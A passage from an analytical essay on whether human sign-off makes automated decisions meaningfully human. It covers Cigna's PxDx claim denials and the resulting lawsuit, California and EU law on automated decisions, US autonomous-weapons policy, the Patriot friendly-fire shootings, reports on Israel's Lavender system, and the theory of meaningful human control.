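The recruiters and teachers in these studies at least saw the case before deciding. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had been refusing claims without opening the patient's file. The report drew on internal records and interviews with former employees, and its allegations of rubber-stamping are among the best documented. Patients have since sued, so a court has had to consider whether a doctor's signature makes a refusal the doctor's decision.

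### How Cigna refused claims in bulk

Many American states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a nurse typically screened the claim before a doctor, called a medical director, examined it. Former executives told the reporters that processing a refusal this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap blood test. The review requirement therefore protected some patients by leading the insurer to pay their claims without review.

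A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, removed that cost. More than a decade ago, a team at Cigna listed tests and treatments, along with the illnesses for which the company would pay for each one. Software compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and flags any pair that isn't on the list. People wrote this matching rule by hand, and it involves no machine learning. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 of them took about ten seconds.

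According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 in the same period. At that rate, this is about 40 hours of work, or roughly an hour per working day. Five minutes per claim would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases, so the company knew the pace.

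The rule can lead to the refusal of a justified claim, as happened to Nick van Terheyden. His doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although people normally find out about a deficiency by taking the test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

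The software appears to have applied its list correctly. The mistake was to treat two codes as a full description of a patient, and a doctor could only have noticed it by opening the file. Bail judges and child welfare screeners did better than a score when they had information it lacked. Cigna's doctors could have had such information too, but according to the former employees, the doctors didn't see it as part of the process.

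### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that nobody is refused care because the reviews take place after treatment. It also said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. A former executive found it hard to believe that PxDx was built to speed up payment, because Cigna had been paying all of these claims before.

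Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, gave a different defence when he told the reporters that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right about nearly all of them, longer reviews would have changed few decisions, and signing denials in bulk mostly saved money on paperwork. But Cigna can't know what share of the denials were correct without examining a sample of the files.

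Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, the plaintiffs allege "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna replies that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a refusal only if they agreed with it. It also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

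In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise when it used PxDx because its doctors approved or refused the claims. Drozd held that this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button". He added that, according to the allegations, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

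Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the ruling does not decide the merits. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' account is true and ask only whether it would break the law. Drozd dismissed much of the case. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to rebut it. Drozd also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term entitling them to the money.

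The surviving claims are therefore about how Cigna made its decisions. On Drozd's reading, an insurer can wrong a patient by failing to provide the doctor's decision it promised, even if it never had to pay for the test.

One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), and only one of the other two still has a claim under California law. By late August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to argue that they should represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused this way. When they filed that request, no trial had tested either side's account of what the doctors did. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

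### California's rule for clinicians

When the patients sued, California law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna could still argue about what making that decision involves.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to review claims but bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software must also take account of the individual patient's situation and may not rely solely on data about groups, and regulators can inspect it.

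Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would make little difference under this law, which covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), a guidance note for insurers, refers to them all as "decision support tools". The rules also appear to cover reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operates, according to the law firm Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management*. They don't cover everyone in a Cigna plan, because many large employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law largely shields such plans from state insurance rules.

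Requiring the doctor to consider the patient's history gives a regulator something to check, because a doctor who never opened the record cannot have considered it. But the law sets no minimum time, so a doctor could appear to comply by opening each file for ten seconds.

The rule's scope is also unclear. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read it as requiring a clinician to decide on medical necessity even when the result is an approval. Under this reading, insurers could no longer approve such claims automatically. That would hardly help patients, since approvals do not harm them and doctors' time would be better spent on refusals. The ban on software mentions only denying, delaying or modifying care, which seems the more sensible limit.

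### Credit scores and Article 22

European law addresses the same question through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an online loan application is one of the regulation's own examples. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

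The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a token human reviewer. If a bank lets its software refuse applicants, it has to fit one of the exceptions and provide these safeguards. If an employee signs each refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant may end up with fewer rights even though the signature didn't affect the decision. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating" human involvement. They also said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and have some real influence on the result.

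In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what it knew about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lenders made the decisions.

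The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

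So the Court considered how much the score influenced the decision, rather than who formally made it. The EDPS recommends a similar approach, presuming that a system is making the decision wherever staff rely heavily on it. This is a better test than checking whether a person signed off, but frequent agreement between staff and the score doesn't establish influence on its own. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank and its loan officers refuse 980. If the same officers would have refused 950 of them after reading only their bank statements, the score changed few decisions. If they would have refused 500, it changed about half. To tell these situations apart, the bank would have to hide the score in some cases, as Dane County did in its bail hearings.

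The judgment also leaves the knowledge needed for a good review split between the lender and the credit agency. A loan officer can find out that an applicant missed payments because of a hospital stay, but doesn't know how much those payments lowered the score. Someone at the credit agency can find that out, but has never spoken to the applicant. Unless the two companies share information, an applicant who uses the right to human intervention at either one gets a reviewer with only part of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

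### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. It applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants, or set prices for life and health insurance. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

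The opening paragraphs of the article require the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

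The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
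- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

Much of this matches the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access, and the power to override or stop the system is causal power. The list does not mention the overseer's intentions. A separate article requires deployers to support overseers and to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A loan officer can have all of these and still work under a manager who rewards speed.

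The item about automation bias is unusual, because few laws name a finding from psychology. It is also probably the weakest item on the list, because it calls for awareness, which may not change behaviour. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals still shifted towards the model's preferences after researchers had warned them that it could lead them to discriminate. A provider could satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning that does not affect anyone's decisions.

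The fifth paragraph, the most concrete, bars deployers from acting on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as a network of cameras with face recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are some of the most likely users, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there. If each checker lets through 40% of wrong matches and they judge independently, a wrong match gets past both only 16% of the time. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and copies it, the figure stays at 40%, so nearly all of the benefit depends on the checks being separate. The second check also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5% of them, together they reject almost 10%.

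None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because technical standards, which would give providers a recognised way to comply, were behind schedule. The EDPS's 2025 paper and 2026 checklist are not binding on banks or insurers.

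PxDx would probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, and its list of high-risk insurance uses covers pricing and risk assessment but not handling private claims. A patient in Europe would have a better chance under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers any automated processing of personal data. It seems odd that the stricter oversight rules should depend on how developers made the software, since an insurer can turn down as many people with a matching list as with a neural network.

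### Whether the duty rests on a real ability

Legislators who require oversight assume that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm, or that human involvement be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice, including his own experiments with Chen, and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight functions the policies assign them.

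Green also argues that an oversight requirement that doesn't work is worse than having none. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can point to the official who has the last word, which makes it harder for critics to object. The vendor can blame the agency for using the tool badly, and the agency can blame the official. Without the requirement, the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself. This argument depends on a guess about politics, since an agency with no such rule might have used the algorithm without an official to check it and without defending it. But there are examples of the pattern, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The EDPS reports that its providers relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many of those doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it, and in some cases this led to delays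 or potentially harmful treatment.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review this justification and approve or reject it before the agency could use the algorithm. This moves the burden of proof from the individual official, who has to find each error, to the agency that wants the system.

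That official can end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier called a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technical system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Elish argues, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that people do not do well when they must jump into an emergency at the last minute.

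One medical director signed van Terheyden's refusal letter, and he suspected at first that she had not taken much care with his case. But other people had written the list, designed the batches and counted the claims. The comparison with an airline pilot in an emergency is imperfect, because the pilot has little choice, whereas a licensed doctor can decline to sign. Still, a complaint against her alone would have left the list and the scorecards in place.

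The EDPS's 2025 paper extends this scepticism into a list of twelve assumptions that organisations make and shouldn't. They fall into three groups:

- About the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people and machines together: that automation doesn't affect human judgement; that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; that supervisors have the authority to decide; that people and machines combined do better; that supervisors have workable means to override; that explanations improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
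- About people: that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and want to do it.

The word "solely" rests on the assumption that a supervised decision isn't automated. The EDPS illustrates this assumption with a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided what happened to each suspect, but in practice they often followed the rating. Its example of overseers without authority is the algorithm that England's exam regulator applied to school grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. In the Basque Country, judges received risk scores for domestic violence but often lacked the training to use them.

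The EDPS picked these examples of failure to make a point, so they can't show how often oversight fails. The Allegheny County screeners who resisted miscalculated scores are a counterexample to what several critics of the assumptions claim. The list is more useful as a set of questions for an organisation to answer about its own reviewers than as evidence that those reviewers will fail.

### A duty with conditions attached

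A defender of oversight laws can reply that Green's evidence counts against vague duties. An organisation can easily meet a requirement that "a person must be involved" by getting a signature. If the duty instead specifies what the person must look at, how much time they get, what they may change and how the organisation will test them, an outsider can check whether the organisation has complied.

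Parts of such a duty already exist. California specifies what the clinician must consider. The European guidelines on Article 22 require the reviewer to have authority to change the result, and the AI Act also requires competence and training. Deployers can be fined under the Act up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Drozd was willing to treat time as evidence, and he needed no theory of judgement to conclude that 1.2 seconds, if true, left no room for oversight.

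None of these laws requires an organisation to measure what share of the machine's errors its reviewers correct, or how many correct decisions they change to wrong ones, although both determine whether review improves decisions. A legislature that added this requirement would be adopting half of Green's proposal, because the organisation would have to prove that its reviewers can do the job. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what should happen if the reviewers can't. Green would stop the agency from using the system. A company under an oversight duty would more likely retrain its staff and keep using it, so the law would need to set a date by which the company must either prove that its reviewers can do the job or stop using the system.

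Requiring a test of human reviewers is easier for some decisions than for others. Doctors can often agree afterwards whether a blood test was justified, so an insurer could test its reviewers on claims with known answers. Banks and employers often have no such answers. A law can still require that their reviewers have time, authority and information, but nobody can show directly that the review improved anything.

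Such a duty would cost money, and some organisations would respond by reviewing fewer cases, which isn't necessarily bad. When a proper review cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, the company paid many small claims without one.

### Detecting a rubber stamp

Regulators need measurements to enforce these rules, but each available measurement can mislead them. Time per case is the easiest to collect. The EDPS notes that the time a reviewer needs depends on the task, since it is quicker to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Similarly, a doctor can confirm in a second or two that a pair of codes isn't on a list, but can't judge in that time whether a patient needed a test. So a very short time is strong evidence of inadequate review only once the regulator has settled which of these tasks the law requires.

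An average review time can also obscure large differences between cases. Suppose a doctor signs 950 refusals in bulk at 0.2 seconds each and spends 20 seconds on each of another 50. The average is about 1.2 seconds, although 50 patients' cases got a brief look and the rest got none. A long average doesn't show that reviews were careful either, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and will have a reason to do so if the regulator sets a minimum review time.

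Appeals can reveal that a refusal was wrong, but only if the patient appeals. In its planning, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. ProPublica later reported that, according to a congressional committee, patients in Cigna's plans for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, appealed about one in five refusals of requests for procedures, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Nobody knows whether PxDx refusals would be overturned as often. Suppose that 5% of 300,000 patients had appealed and 80% of them had won. Cigna would have reversed 12,000 refusals, and 285,000 would never have been checked. The true share of wrong refusals could then be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on how many of the unchecked ones were wrong.

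Some patients give up on a $350 bill because appealing is a nuisance, so the low appeal rate doesn't show that patients accept the insurer's decisions. Van Terheyden, who persisted, was a doctor himself. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the 80% success rate too high for those who don't appeal. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the original review was careless. Cigna says its medical directors reverse refusals when they receive new information showing that a service was necessary, and a careful reviewer would also have refused without that information.

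Computer logs can show whether the reviewer opened the file, but not whether they read it. A doctor who refused 1,000 claims without opening any of the records cannot have weighed the patients' histories, whatever their override rate was. Written reasons have a similar weakness, because staff can paste the same paragraph into every file, though a regulator can search for identical paragraphs.

An insurer could directly measure how well its doctors catch errors by giving them hidden test cases, made from refusals that an independent reviewer has overturned. If the doctors approve these refusals as readily as all the others, their review isn't detecting mistakes. The test will overestimate or underestimate how many errors they catch if its cases differ from ordinary ones, and cases that reach an independent reviewer come from unusually persistent patients. The insurer also has to include correct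 refusals, because otherwise a doctor who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

The remaining option is to have a second doctor decide a random sample of claims without seeing what the software recommended. Doctors disagree with each other anyway, so the insurer needs two blind opinions on each sampled claim to know how much disagreement is normal. If two blind doctors differ on 10% of claims, and the signed decisions differ from the blind ones on 30%, the software is probably influencing the signed decisions in a way the medical evidence doesn't explain. Close agreement between signed and blind decisions is harder to interpret, because when the software is nearly always right, a doctor who signs everything unread will agree with the blind reviewers almost as often as one who reads every page.

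## Military targeting and the human on the loop

A missile strike can't be undone, whereas Cigna could still pay for a blood test seven months after refusing it. Soldiers who check a machine's targets may also have less time than a doctor reviewing insurance claims, and may die if they hesitate. Military policy has nevertheless relied on much the same idea as insurance law, that a person somewhere in the process supplies the judgement.

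### Loops and "appropriate levels"

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divides robotic weapons into three categories by their level of human involvement. In-the-loop weapons attack only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons let an operator override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force without any human input. The report also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is so limited that it is "effectively out-of-the-loop", but doesn't specify how limited that is.

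In the same month, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive's definitions, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on its target after launch, engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. This category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, which Human Rights Watch (2013) matched to its own on-the-loop category.

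The central rule of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. The 2023 revision kept that wording, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association complained that the revision still left the phrase unclear. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for those talks, arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. On this reading, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to switch a weapon on, even if nobody looks at the individual targets.

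The directive's other requirements are more specific. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them.

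Semi-autonomous weapons don't need that senior review, and neither do autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that can destroy their targets, as long as the targets are objects, not people. These weapons may defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, or protect deployed vehicles that are remotely piloted or autonomous. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which may include software that only recommends whom to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that leads from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

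### The disputes of 2026

The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided early in 2026 that companies supplying AI models must accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon took coercive actions against the company in February and March, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes these actions as unprecedented. The two sides disagreed about who may set limits on how the models are used. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so Anthropic's restriction on these weapons was stricter than the government's policy.

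On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit what the government does with their products.

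Some in Congress worried that the update would remove safeguards. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary what would reduce the risks if a hurried revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over force. One of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Tan (2026) thinks the more basic problem is that nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is.

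The April revision of the US military's targeting manual, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The official's statement is consistent with the manual if it describes only current practice. It could also remain true once AI initiates actions, if the department came to regard fewer decisions as critical.

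UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats got draft international rules changed at UN talks in Geneva. According to the report, the changes removed a requirement for a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably". The draft is only advisory so far. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language account of the same report, adds that the session ended on September 4 and that states will discuss the draft's future in November. It also says that the Pentagon had not issued its new directive by the end of September, several weeks after the deadline. The directive's 2023 wording therefore appears to remain in force.

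### Two Patriot shootings

Gallego's question about friendly fire arose earlier with Patriot, an American air defence system. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, and launches missiles to intercept them. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it. The crew works in a closed cabin and sees the objects only as tracks and symbols on a screen.

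On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected an object descending towards it. The computer classified the object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's equipment sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired and destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen.

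The board, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It thought the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power. But it found that the computer's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the threat from Iraq. Training had focused on recognising threats, and much less on false alarms. The battery was working alone because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew couldn't consult the wider air picture. They had the power to wait, but their training and their screen gave them little reason to. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

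Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to write the 2012 directive, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so when the launchers became ready they fired, without anyone having given an order to fire. (Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar had also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar.)

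In a 2005 summary of its own inquiry, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak communication between air defence units, and the way the army had designed Patriot to be used. The system operated largely automatically, and the army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". The board pointed out that this made sense for defence against a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries operating, friendly aircraft could have appeared on a Patriot screen millions of times. At two million appearances, a system that made a fatal mistake once in a million would still shoot down two aircraft. No crew could have learned from experience to expect an error that rare, which is a reason to cover it in training. The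 board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would need different software and displays as well as different training.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender applied machine learning to surveillance data to rate people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members.

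An officer still had to approve each person. According to the sources, officers often took about 20 seconds to do this, mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in such roles. One source said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Staff had earlier checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The sources said the army then approved the system for wide use and no longer required officers to examine the underlying intelligence.

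If the error rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of those people had at most a loose connection to an armed group. At 20 seconds a name, a single officer would have needed about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to check them all. Checking sex could catch only one kind of mistake. The sources said Lavender confused militants with police and civil defence workers, relatives, and men who had the same name or had been given a militant's old phone. Most of these errors would pass the check. If ten names in every 100 were wrong and nine of those ten were men, an officer who checked only sex would catch one error in ten, however carefully they checked.

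The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military is allowed to attack, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Such a rule could exist and the report could still be accurate, because officers under pressure could spend only 20 seconds on the required examination. But the two accounts of what the software does contradict each other, and outsiders can't inspect the software or the records. The report is more credible than a single leak because its sources agree with each other, though their agreement doesn't show how typical their units were.

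### Who was in the loop

The Patriot crew facing the Tornado had three times as long as officers reportedly spent approving a Lavender target. The crew also checked for a friendly signal, which could in principle have changed their minds. Yet by the usual labels, Lavender as reported was the more cautious design, because an officer had to approve the target before any attack on a marked person, which puts a human in the loop. Patriot in automatic mode had a human only on the loop.

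The labels don't usefully distinguish the two Patriot shootings. By the board's account, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado themselves, whereas the launchers fired at the Hornet automatically. Neither crew had an independent way to find out that the computer had misclassified an aircraft as a missile. Adding a launch button in the second case would have given someone another chance to stop the launch, but that person would have seen the same misclassification.

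The officers reviewing Lavender's names could perhaps have opened an intelligence file and found, for example, that a phone had changed hands. If the sources are right, the information existed and the procedure discouraged people from looking at it. This makes Lavender more like Cigna's batches of refusals than like the Patriot cabin, so the remedies would differ too. Longer review might have helped with Lavender, but a Patriot crew given another minute would also have needed a link to the air picture, or at least the knowledge that waiting was worthwhile.

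### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the demand for "meaningful human control" in 2013, without a precise account of what makes control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions if those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole system of people, machines and institutions, and set two conditions:

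- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: its actions can be traced to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve individual actions, and a system could fail both even if someone pressed a button to approve each one.

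Patriot fell short on tracking. Its commanders wanted to protect troops without shooting down their own side, but the software responded to the shape of a flight path and a missing signal, and barely to the fact that almost everything in the air was friendly. It would have behaved the same way if Iraq had been firing many such missiles. Tracing is harder to assess. The crews don't meet the condition, because they didn't understand how the classification could fail. Engineers may have understood the software, and commanders had decided to send out a battery without its communications, but it isn't clear that any one person understood how the software would behave in a battery without communications.

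As the sources describe it, Lavender also failed at tracking. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a system that tracked this requirement would have to hold back doubtful names. The sources said instead that commanders could get more targets by lowering the rating at which someone counted as a militant. The system's output then followed the commanders' demand for targets rather than the legal requirement. Tracing may succeed here, because commanders who approved the system after seeing a 10% error rate knew roughly what it would do. Responsibility would then fall on them and not on the officer with 20 seconds, which is better than letting that officer become a moral crumple zone. On the military's account, by contrast, the analysts who examined each target would be responsible.

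These verdicts took some interpretation, and critics object that the two conditions are hard to measure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no scale for how well a system must track reasons, and people in the same chain of command may have different reasons. Tracing depends on what someone understood, which investigators usually have to reconstruct afterwards. Later work has tried to make the conditions more practical. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), for instance, derive four properties that engineers can design for, including that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

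Tracking can be tested in part. Developers could give the software two flight paths that differ only in whether the aircraft is in a corridor reserved for friendly traffic, and see whether the classification changes. An army could hide known errors among the names its officers review to see whether they catch them, as an insurer could with claims. Such tests show whether a particular fact affects the result, but someone still has to decide which facts should affect it.

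Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, would restrict machines to descriptions that people can check if necessary, such as "loitering" or "solitary", and leave evaluative terms such as "suspicious" to people. This gives him a strong objection to Lavender. "Militant" sounds like a description, but in this setting it comes close to "someone we may kill", and one source said the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A machine could instead report that a phone had contacted certain numbers and leave the officer to decide what followed. Patriot is a harder case for Robbins because "anti-radiation missile" is purely descriptive. His objection would have to rest on the requirement that people can check the description, which the crew could not do in a minute without communications.

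### When waiting costs lives

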